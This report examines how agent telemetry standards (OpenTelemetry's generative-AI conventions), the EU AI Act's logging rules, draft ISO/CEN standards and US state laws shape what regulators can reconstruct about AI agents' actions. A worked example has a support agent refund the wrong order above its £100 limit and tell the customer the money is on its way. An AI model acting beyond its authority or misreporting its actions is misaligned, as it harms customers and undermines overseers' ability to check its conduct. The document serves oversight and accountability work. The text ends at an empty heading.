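# How telemetry standards shape what regulators of AI agents can see

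## What is agent telemetry, and how does it become evidence for a regulator?

Agent telemetry is the data that an AI agent's software sends out about its own operation. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a payment. Each request to run a tool is a tool call. Companies collect telemetry mainly to find faults and control costs. But when an agent causes harm, the same data may be the best record of what the agent did, and regulators, auditors and courts then have to work from it.

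Regulators depend on the record more with agents than with ordinary software. An ordinary program executes instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, so an investigator can learn a good deal by reading the code. During a single run, an agent may make a plan, choose a model, call a tool, hand part of the task to another agent and revise its assumptions, according to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for such systems. The code does not show which of these things the agent did on a given day. Running the agent again does not show this either, because the same request can take a different path, as *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) notes of agents that write software.

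### Logs, spans and traces

The simplest kind of telemetry is a log, which is a message with a time on it, such as "refund issued, 14:03". The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind the dominant tracing standard, cautions that logs usually lack context and need not belong to any particular request. In a busy shop, lines from hundreds of conversations go into the same file, and nothing ties the refund at 14:03 to the customer who asked for it.

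Tracing adds that tie. A span records one timed step, with a name, a start, an end and a set of named fields called attributes. In the primer's example, a visitor loads a page from a web shop, and the attributes include the type of request ("GET"), the address of the page ("/webshop/articles/4") and the response code (200, meaning success). A trace links all the spans that belong to one request. Each span carries the identifiers of its trace and of its parent, the span that started it, so software can rebuild the whole request as a tree. According to *Agent Observability*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the span at the top of an agent's tree covers the entire run, and the spans below it cover individual calls to the model and to tools.

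A schema is the agreed list of fields in a record, with their names, types and meanings. OpenTelemetry calls its shared vocabulary of spans and attributes "semantic conventions". Without a shared schema, one company's developers might store an order number under "order_id" and another's under "ref", and a tool would need a translation for each company's records to search both.

### Where tracing came from

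Google's engineers developed this form of tracing for services such as web search, not for AI agents. A single search could involve thousands of machines and many services, each built by a different team. An engineer who saw that searches were slow might not know which services had taken part or which one was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes software that gave every traced request an identifier and passed it from machine to machine. Dapper ran on nearly all of Google's production machines. Earlier research systems, such as Magpie and X-Trace, had used similar ideas.

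Speed and storage limited what Dapper kept. In a test on a web search cluster, tracing every request raised the average response time by 16.3%, while tracing one request in 1,024 made no measurable difference. The first production version therefore kept about one trace in 1,024, a practice known as sampling. Sigelman and colleagues argued that little was lost, because in a busy service a notable pattern that appears once will appear thousands of times. Users wanted traces to stay available for at least two weeks. To protect privacy and security, Dapper stored the names of the calls between machines but not their contents, and developers who wanted more detail had to add it deliberately.

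These were sensible choices for finding a slow server, although Dapper did not always reveal the root cause, because a request might be slow only because others had queued ahead of it. The data also proved useful for purposes its designers had not planned, including checking that applications used the proper level of authentication or encryption. Sigelman and colleagues thought such checks gave greater assurance than audits of source code. Telemetry that engineers design for themselves can therefore serve an overseer too, provided the engineers chose to record what the overseer needs to know.

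Dapper was internal to Google. Elsewhere, each vendor of monitoring software had its own format, and a customer who wanted to change vendors had to replace one company's code with another's throughout its systems. OpenTelemetry's account of its own history describes this lock-in as a central problem. The project began in May 2019 as a merger of two earlier efforts, OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus. In May 2026 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the industry body that hosts it, granted it "graduated" status, which requires wide use in production, stable interfaces and an independent security audit, among other things. The conventions for AI agents are much newer, and the project still describes them as "emerging". Their stated purpose is similar to Dapper's. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and the possible causes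 are the model, a slow tool call and a loop of retries.

### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent answer support messages. The agent's written instructions allow it to refund up to £100 by itself, and larger refunds need a manager. A customer asks for a refund on order A1001, which cost £60. The agent searches the support notes and finds an outdated one that lists another customer's order, A1010, as awaiting a refund. It refunds A1010, which cost £140, and tells the first customer that the money is on its way. The trace has six spans, and the first is the parent of the other five.

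| Span | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | The customer asks for a refund on A1001; the agent replies | None |
| Model call | The model decides to search the support notes | None |
| Tool call: search notes | The notes system returns the stale note naming A1010 | None |
| Model call | The model decides to refund A1010 | None |
| Tool call: issue refund | The payment service refunds £140 on A1010 | None |
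| Model call | The model writes a reply confirming the refund | None |

Every step is recorded as successful, which is correct under the usual rules. OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors* counts an operation as failed if it throws an exception (a signal that the software could not carry on) or returns an error in some other way. Here the notes system found a note, and the payment service received a valid order number and paid. The £100 limit existed only in the agent's instructions, so the payment service could not check the amount against it.

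The case is invented but plausible. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built a set of test traces around much the same fault, in which an agent picks up a reference that is valid but wrong for the task, and a later step successfully updates the wrong record. A final check catches the mismatch in their traces, but the shop has no such check, so its first sign of trouble will probably be a complaint. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a collection of test tasks for business agents, includes a support desk with two look-alike customer accounts and a rule that larger refunds need approval. Refund requests are also among the worked examples in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under that guidance, a business is responsible for its agent in the same way as for an employee,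 even if another company designed the agent, and a breach of consumer law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

Suppose the complaint arrives and the shop's engineer opens the trace to find where the run went wrong. An alert for errors or delays would not have gone off, since there were none. The engineer can still read through the trace by hand, and will find the stale note quickly if the shop recorded the text that the tools returned.

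The finance team wants to know what the run cost. Of the readers' questions, this is the easiest to answer, because model providers typically charge by the token, a short piece of text, and token counts are standard in agent telemetry. Google Cloud's *Observability for AI agent developers* recommends collecting them to help "optimize resource consumption".

The customer wants to know why the agent promised them money that never came. Answering that requires the contents of the note and the order number that the agent passed to the payment service. OpenTelemetry's conventions cover the full text of prompts, tool calls and results, but recording it is opt-in.

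To establish who authorised the refund and whether the agent kept to its limit, the regulator would need a record of whose permission the agent was acting under, what limit that permission set on the day, and whether a manager had approved an exception. The sequence of steps does not contain these facts, however finely an engineer divides it. Under the CMA guidance, someone with appropriate experience should regularly check that an agent's refund decisions reflect the time limits and amounts due in each case. A reviewer inside the shop would need some of the same facts for that check.

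### From the schema to the regulator

A fact of this kind reaches a regulator through telemetry only if the schema has a field for it, the software fills in the field, the company keeps the trace, the record is still intact when someone reads it, and someone has the right to demand it.

The telemetry may never record which permission the agent used for the £140 refund. Suppose the shop was recalling a faulty kettle that week, and a manager had given the agent a second, temporary permission to refund recalled goods up to £200. Order A1010 was a kettle. The six spans would be identical whether the agent was acting under the recall permission, and kept to its limit, or under its ordinary permission, and went £40 over its limit.

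*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves the general point. It calls such a permission a delegation, meaning the passing of authority to act from a person or agent to another agent. Let T stand for everything in the telemetry: the events, their attributes and the links between parent and child spans. Let A stand for the true assignment of each event to a delegation. If no attribute in T depends on A, then T looks the same under A as under some different assignment A′, and no method that starts from T alone can tell the two apart. The paper's six-event example is faulty, but the proof does not need it. The example assigns the events once by trace and once by tool, but every event from the tool in question falls in the same trace, so the two assignments coincide. The proof is short because its premise is already close to its conclusion,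 and it does not apply to a schema that records the delegation. Without such a record, an analyst cannot work out authority from the order and nesting of the steps.

Mishra and Sharad think one extra field would not be quite enough. It would also need rules about who may issue a delegation identifier, how the identifier passes to any further agents, and what an empty field means. Without a rule for empty fields, an investigator cannot distinguish an action that nobody delegated from a gap in the telemetry.

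*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out that a span can carry almost any fact if developers write the code for it, so the shop could make up for the missing field by inventing its own attribute for the permission. But only the shop would know what the attribute meant. A regulator comparing fifty shops would need an explanation from each, and most of them would probably never have thought to add such an attribute.

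Where the schema does have a field, the software may leave it empty, as it does with message contents when nobody opts in. A filled field may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Wong and Chen distinguish what an agent's software reported from what the machine did. The record of a command, for example, does not prove that the corresponding program ran. In the shop's case, the trace contains a report of a refund, but the payment provider's ledger is better evidence that money moved.

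Then the shop has to keep the trace. At Dapper's original sampling rate, the chance that this one survived would be about one in a thousand. Sampling that heavily works for diagnosing slow servers, because important patterns recur thousands of times, but a mistaken payment may happen only once and still matter a great deal to the person waiting for the money. Dapper's collection system also kept or dropped whole traces, never single spans, so a discarded run would leave no fragments in the store. A small shop may not need to sample at all, since Sigelman and colleagues observed that services with dozens of requests per second, rather than tens of thousands, can trace every one. For such a shop, the deletion date may be the greater danger. If traces are deleted after two weeks, this one will be gone by the time the customer notices the missing £60 on next month's bank statement.

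Digital signatures can help show that a surviving record is intact. According to Kainan and Hershman, a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the record, and an edited record fails the check. A signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true, and it does not prevent anyone from deleting the record. If the shop signs a trace that has no field for the permission, the regulator receives an authentic record that omits the permission.

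The power to demand records comes into play only at this point. A regulator may be able to order the shop to hand over everything it holds, but the order cannot produce a trace that the shop discarded last month or a permission that its software never recorded. Investigators do have other sources. The payment ledger will show £140 going out on A1010, and the manager can testify about the recall. That evidence establishes that the second permission existed, but not that the agent was acting under it. The regulator could ask a human clerk which permission they were acting under, but an agent's session ends and leaves no colleague to question, as Kainan and Hershman put it. A model asked afterwards will generate a new answer without any memory of the run. Mishra and Sharad therefore conclude that software must capture the delegation at the moment of execution. A law meant to secure that evidence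 has to impose a duty to record it before anything goes wrong.

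## What does the law require to be recorded, and who fills in the details?

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires automatic logging in high-risk AI systems, although this duty does not apply yet. Some of these systems are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Others do work listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Refunding online orders is not on that list, so the shop's agent would probably be exempt even if the shop traded in the EU.

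### What the AI Act requires

Article 12, the main rule, requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to log events that help identify when it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when it has changed substantially. The logs must also help the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor the system. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.

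For most systems, the article does not list any fields to record. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Companies have to work it out from the system's purpose and their own assessment of its risks.

Suppose an employer lets an agent reject applicants for warehouse jobs, but wants a manager to approve any rejection for a supervisor's post. The agent rejects an applicant for supervisor without that approval. A log of the application, the score and the rejection would arguably satisfy Article 12, since it would let someone check the agent's decisions for bias. The article does not expressly require the log to include the manager's approval or the limit on the agent's authority.

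*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading, under which the logs most systems keep record too little to meet Article 12 where people and AI share high-risk work. These logs cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. They do not capture confusion over roles, delegation and oversight, which causes many of the serious failures in such work. The reading is plausible, because an employer can hardly monitor whether an agent keeps to its permissions without a record of them. But it depends on what the article's purposes imply, and a provider could in good faith conclude that the usual logs are enough.

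The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 12(3), the logs of such a system must include at least:

- the start and end of each use;
- the database against which the system checked its input;
- the input that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

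An investigator could use these fields to find the officers who confirmed a mistaken match, but the employer's log doesn't have to include an equivalent entry for the manager. Lawmakers were evidently able to list the required fields, but they did so for only one kind of system.

Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Six months would have been long enough for the shop's customer, who noticed the missing money on the next bank statement. Each company must keep only the logs it controls, so if the employer's agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold none of them. Neither article imposes a duty on an outside firm that supplies one of the agent's tools.

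Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The original Act told the European Commission, the EU's executive, to set a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power, partly to give providers more flexibility. The Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. A compulsory template would have standardised the plan, not the logs, but might have led providers to collect similar data.

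Article 73 generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident caused by a high-risk system, or 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents also include serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Authorities can demand the logs under Article 21, but only those under the provider's control. Under Article 74 they can also get access to documentation, the data used in development and, in some cases, source code. These powers are broad, but the logs will contain only what the provider chose to record under Article 12.

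### How a standard fills the gap

EU product law commonly leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a legal requirement, and can then cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, Article 40 gives any provider that follows it a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers.

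Providers don't have to use the standard, but a provider that designs its logs another way has to show for itself that they are good enough. An authority can rebut the presumption, although it would have to explain why a method the Commission cited fell short. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system and no outside body checks it before sale. The standard may therefore be the only detailed description of adequate logging that anyone consults before the system goes into use.

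Two draft standards deal with logging: ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies, and prEN 18229-1, from CEN and CENELEC ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one fits that content to the AI Act and includes the annex that supports the presumption of conformity. Both must be bought, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the European draft from €90.50.

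### What the two drafts leave to the provider

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, uses "shall" mostly for the process of choosing what to log. A company shall consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant events to log. The wording is weaker for the contents of a log entry. An entry "can" include a time, a source, a type of event, the data itself and a severity level, and entries about events "should" have timestamps. The system must make it possible to trace links between events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. An annex offers an optional sample data model.

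According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, the draft also requires logs to capture error codes and messages, their severity, and how the system handled the failure, including any retries and escalation. Logs must also capture times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An engineer debugging a system needs most of these fields. No step in the shop's refund raised an error, so the error fields would have been empty. But the draft also lists a user's request and its outcome as triggers for logging, so a log might still show that the customer asked about one order and the agent refunded another.

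The draft's documentation rules would help regulators somewhat. They would require each provider to explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, and to specify the data structures of its logs. A regulator comparing fifty companies might still face fifty formats, but each would be documented.

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, lists regulators among the readers of the logs. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a much clearer goal than the Act provides.

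The goal is also narrower than an investigator might want. When the employer's agent rejected the would-be supervisor without approval, it was the right version and was screening applicants, as the provider had intended. The log could therefore meet the test in the definition and still omit the limit the agent broke, unless the provider's description of the intended purpose included that limit.

Under prEN 18229-1, the provider also sets the level of traceability, and the hazards it has identified determine which further requirements apply. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far more than six months. But the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these, so a mistaken £140 refund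 would probably not count.

There are good reasons to give providers this discretion. The drafts have to cover systems as different as credit scoring and medical devices, and a single list of events would suit few of these systems. The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 points out that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log" until a system is running, and that logging adds cost and can slow the system down. prEN 18229-1 accordingly includes a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

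The weakness is that an authority may later investigate the same company that chose which events to log. The aai-institute advises providers to ask their developers whether existing logs already cover each risk, and to weigh the costs and benefits of logging anything new. The provider pays for an extra field, but much of the benefit may go to an applicant or a regulator, so a provider could follow that advice honestly and still log too little. If the Commission cites a standard built on the provider's own risk assessment, an authority that wanted more logging would first have to challenge that assessment rather than simply point to a missing field.

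### Late standards and later duties

Neither logging standard had been published by early December 2026. Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, and *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a listing on the technology standards tracking site StandICT.eu, still showed it at that stage in December. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026. The only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far, published in October, covers quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated that month.

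The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The duties in Article 12 were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, and moved the dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
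| Listed uses, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus attributes the delay both to late standards and to member states' lateness in setting up their national authorities, without saying how much each contributed. Lawmakers concluded that without the authorities, and without standards or other guidance, compliance would cost so much more that the original date was no longer justified. The logging duty was already law, but it was delayed partly because committees had not finished the standards that would specify what it required.

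The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first of those dates. The Commission would still have to cite it after that.

The Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 but kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 for Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents. Because it also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the monitoring and incident duties probably have no systems to apply to until December 2027. Many older systems will be exempt for longer, because a provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August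 2030 in any case. Developers tend to revise agents often, which may bring many of them under the rules sooner, but an unchanged hiring agent from 2027 could lawfully run for years without the logs that Article 12 requires.

### Incident reports and audits in three American states

Several American states instead regulate the developers of the most capable models, whatever customers use the models for. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares the main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

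SB 53 comes closest to prescribing a format. California's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 listed the date, the reasons and a similar statement. These fields are for a report written after the incident, and they do not determine what the AI system records while it runs. A developer with poor logs could fill in every one of them.

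The threshold for a report is also high, and the refund and the rejected job applicant would fall well below it. California's definition of a reportable incident includes deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Regular audits could improve records indirectly, because an auditor who finds no evidence that a safeguard works can object before anyone is hurt. How much this helps will depend on what evidence auditors agree to treat as sufficient. None of the three laws appears to prescribe a format for the records agents leave as they work.

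### Can regulators simply demand more?

A regulator with strong legal powers can order a company to hand over information without waiting for an AI logging law. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

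The FTC Act also lets the agency go beyond existing files and require written reports, answers to questions and sworn testimony. An executive can explain what a safeguard was supposed to do, and an engineer can describe an agent's normal permissions. That may be all the FTC needs for questions about a company's policies or its promises to customers. Questions about a single run are harder to answer this way. The shop manager's testimony about the recall, for example, could not establish which permission the agent had used. Outsiders cannot tell from the subpoenas how often such questions go unanswered, because FTC investigations are normally confidential.

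The EU has tried to deal with deletion. The Omnibus puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of enforcement, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and for AI built into very large online platforms. The Office can inspect premises, demand explanations and order a company to retain all data needed to assess compliance, but a retention order can't protect data that was already deleted or never recorded. A company that defies a formal demand for information faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

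A regulator can also punish a company for having no logs, even if nobody learns what the agent did. The threat of a fine may persuade companies to record more, but it depends on what the law requires them to record. If the employer's provider had followed a harmonised standard, and its risk assessment had given no reason to log the manager's approval, the provider would be presumed to have complied with Article 12. The authority would then be trying to fine the provider for omitting a record that the standard had left to the provider's judgement.

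Regulators can require better records for the future. FTC settlements commonly require a company to create and keep specified records for years. A settlement can ensure that a missing field is recorded, but only by one company at a time, and only after an incident has revealed the gap.

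## What does the main tracing standard record about an agent, and what does it leave out?

A company that has to choose its own log fields will probably start with those its software already produces. For AI agents, these increasingly follow OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions for generative AI. The AI Act does not require these conventions, but they are becoming hard to avoid. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, lists four frameworks for building AI software, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, that now emit OpenTelemetry data without added software.

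### The fields on each span

The conventions give every field one of four requirement levels. Compliant software must always fill in required fields, and must fill in conditionally required fields when a stated condition holds, such as the operation ending in an error. It should fill in recommended fields unless the developer has a reason not to. Opt-in fields stay empty until someone turns them on.

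The table below combines two OpenTelemetry documents from shortly before the conventions moved to a new location in mid-2026. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to models and tools, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents.

| Span | Required | Conditionally required | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an agent | Operation, model provider | Agent's name, ID, version and description; model; error type | Server address | Instructions |
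| Invoke an agent | Operation, model provider | The same, plus conversation ID and data source | Model settings, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Call a model | Operation, model provider | Model requested, conversation ID, error type | Model that answered, response ID, settings, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
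| Execute a tool | Operation | Error type | Tool's name, type and description; call ID | Arguments, result |

The first of these spans mainly applies when a company sets up an agent on a remote service, so many agents never produce one. The second covers a whole run and sits at the top of the shop's refund trace. Its fields identify the software. If the shop numbers its versions, a regulator could use the version field to check whether the shop changed the agent between the refund and the complaint.

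The record of a model call has separate fields for the model that the shop requested and the model that answered. These can differ because a request for "gpt-4" might go to a dated release such as "gpt-4-0613". The field for the model provider is less reliable. Many hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the shop's software may record "openai" when another company ran the model. OpenTelemetry allows this. The field need only reflect the software's best knowledge, and the standard suggests using the model names and server address as further clues.

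Tool calls matter most to a regulator because they are how an agent spends money or changes a record, but the standard requires the least detail in their spans. The only unconditional requirement is the operation's name, "execute_tool". The tool's own name was only recommended until version 1.41 made it a required part of the span's title, according to Greptime (2026), which makes a database for telemetry. Arguments, such as the order number that the agent passed to the refund tool, are opt-in.

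A tool call may also leave no span. Applications often run tools in their own code, where automatic tracing may not reach, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand. If the shop's developers wrote the refund function and did not add a span for it, the default trace would show that the model had stopped to call a tool, but not which one.

Runs that involve several agents are harder to compare. A later edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a "workflow" span for a coordinated group of agents, but software should report one only if it can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. The CrewAI framework, which has a distinct concept of a "crew" of agents, should report a workflow, while the ADK framework reports its coordinating agents as ordinary agents. Two companies with similar teams of agents could therefore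 give a regulator traces with different structures.

### Tools that another company runs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools, including tools on another company's servers. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the fields for this protocol, which include the type of request, the protocol version and the address of the resource involved, such as a file or a database table.

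Suppose an outside vendor hosts the shop's support notes. The shop's software records a client span when it sends the search, and the vendor's software records a server span when it handles the search. The request carries the trace's identifier in a standard format called W3C Trace Context, so anyone who has both spans can join them.

Getting hold of both spans is difficult. The vendor keeps the server span in its own storage, sets its own sampling rate and deletion date, and has no obligation under the AI Act to keep logs. It may never have recorded the span at all. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry, cautions that not every MCP implementation emits these spans.

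### A standard still in development

Several makers of tracing software had invented their own field names before OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in early 2024. Groves describes the first versions of the conventions, from mid-2024, as sparse, with nothing for tools or agents. The conventions became much fuller from version 1.37, in mid-2025. The source for the changes below is Greptime, except for the last row, which is from Wang.

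| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; new name for the model provider field |
| 1.38 | Results of evaluations; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | MCP |
| 1.40 | Searches of stored documents; cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Workflows; reasoning tokens; separate spans for remote and local agents |
| 1.42 | Move to a separate repository |

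OpenTelemetry (2026) created that repository on 5 May 2026, and Wang dates the move to June. The old page now holds only a short notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, directing readers to the new one. OpenTelemetry moved the AI conventions so that they could change on their own schedule. By 21 August the new repository had no official release, and its conventions still had the status "Development". Acharya (2026) gives the same status in *The Two-Ledger Model*, a paper from November.

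"Development" means that the project may still rename or remove a field. On the older pages for model and tool calls, the only fields labeled "Stable" are the error type and the server's address and port, which all come from OpenTelemetry's general conventions. Every field specific to AI could still change. A regulator who wanted to require "the OpenTelemetry fields" in August would have had to choose between an outdated numbered version and an unfinished text.

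Old versions also stay in use for a long time. Software that already followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old fields unless the user changes a setting, so that engineers' dashboards don't break after an update. But as a result, two companies can both follow OpenTelemetry's rules and still give a regulator different names for the same fact. According to Groves, even OpenTelemetry's own Python software emitted a format derived from version 1.28 by default in May 2026.

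Other products depart further from the standard. In his informal ranking, Groves found that two of them converted the standard names into their own, one sent every number as text, and one attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. Many companies also write their own tracing code, which ranges from perfect to "wildly off". A dashboard set up with the wrong field name shows a zero and no error message. A regulator who searched fifty companies' traces for refund calls could similarly conclude that a company had issued no refunds when its software had recorded them under another name.

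Some products do not produce full traces. Among coding assistants, according to OpenTelemetry, VS Code Copilot emits traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Anthropic's Claude Code supports traces only in beta.

### The refund, recorded twice

Even if the shop's software follows the conventions in full, by default it will not record instructions, inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry gives several reasons: the text is often large and sensitive, storing it costs money, privacy law may restrict it, and a company may want fewer people to see customers' messages than its operational data. The table uses invented numbers to show the same run with content capture off and on.

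| Span | Recorded by default | Added by content capture |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run | Agent's name and version; conversation ID; 7.9 seconds; no error | The agent's instructions, with the £100 limit; the customer's message about A1001; the final reply |
| Model call | Model's name; 900 tokens in, 60 out; stopped to call a tool | The conversation so far; the model's request to search the notes |
| Tool call: search notes | Tool's name; call ID; no error | The search terms; the stale note naming A1010 |
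| Model call | Model's name; 1,200 tokens in, 380 out; stopped to call a tool | The conversation, now including the note; the model's request to refund A1010 |
| Tool call: issue refund | Tool's name; call ID; no error | The order number, A1010; the payment service's confirmation of £140 |
| Model call | Model's name; 1,300 tokens in, 90 out; finished normally | The reply telling the customer that the money is on its way |

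The default trace lets the finance team calculate what the run cost, but it does not contain an order number. A run that refunded the right order would look the same apart from small differences in timing and token counts, so nobody could tell from the default trace that anything went wrong.

With capture on, the cause is fairly clear. The stale note appears in the search result, and the next model call returns a refund request for the order named in the note. The captured instructions also show the £100 limit. For the regulator, the two versions compare as follows.

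| Question | Capture off | Capture on |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent call the refund tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Which order did it refund, and for how much? | No answer | A1010, for £140 |
| Where did the wrong order number come from? | No answer | Very probably the stale note |
| What did the agent tell the customer? | No answer | The full reply |
| What limit did its instructions set? | No answer | £100 |
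| Was it acting under its ordinary permission or the recall permission? | No answer | No reliable answer |
| Did a manager approve this refund? | No answer | Only if the approval appeared in the conversation |

The last two rows depend on what the captured text happens to contain. If the manager had added the recall permission to the agent's instructions, the trace would show both permissions, but not which one the agent was using for A1010. The recall might appear in the model's reply, which would be a useful clue, but an investigator couldn't count on that. If the manager approved the refund by clicking a button in another system, the conversation might contain no sign of the approval.

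Even with every opt-in field turned on, the record may lack some of the text. The shop's software might record the search of the notes as a "retrieval", a type of span for searches of stored documents, instead of a tool call. Under the conventions, the record of each retrieved document should include at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the document's text is optional. If someone corrected the stale note after the complaint, the identifier would lead an investigator to the corrected version.

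A company can also store the text in a separate system and put only a reference to it on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with large volumes or sensitive data. It could suit investigators too, since a company could let engineers see the trace and reserve the customers' messages for a few authorised people. But the older text lists a common way of recording the references as work still to do, so an investigator may need the company's help to match a span with the stored text.

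### What has no standard field

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists every AI field that existed when the conventions moved. The fields cover the agent, the model and its settings, messages, tools, retrieved documents, tokens and evaluation scores. None records who authorised the agent, which policy applied to an action, or whether a human approved it. The conventions have grown since then, and Wang's account from August includes new operations for planning and memory, but nothing for authority or approval.

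TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* attributes the gap to the conventions being written with developers in mind. A developer can use an agent's name, ID and version to trace a failure to a particular build, but an auditor can't learn from those fields what authority the agent had or what limits applied to it. The field list supports this explanation, since it includes five separate token counts (input, output, reasoning, and two for caching).

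Still, the conventions do not serve every business reader well. Acharya wanted to know how much a company spends on AI for a single order or insurance claim, and found that telemetry recorded the tokens used but not which order or claim they were used for. His proposed ledger therefore takes its token fields from OpenTelemetry and adds its own identifiers for the transaction and its outcome. The shop's finance team could not work out the AI cost of order A1010 from the default trace either.

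The nearest existing fields are those for evaluations, which hold the name of a test, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The shop could run an automated check after each refund and record a failure whenever the amount exceeded £100. This would have flagged the £140 refund, which nothing else in the trace does. But if the check didn't account for the recall, it would have recorded a failure even for a refund that the manager had allowed.

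Some vendors have built their own extensions. Microsoft offers a span for "guardrail" evaluations, automated security checks on a model call or tool call. It places this span beneath the call it protects. TrueFoundry's software for running agents produces events for approvals, although Wang does not claim that it follows the latest OpenTelemetry conventions. So engineers can record these facts, and some already do, but there are no shared names or meanings for them.

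### Why the reasoning is counted but not recorded

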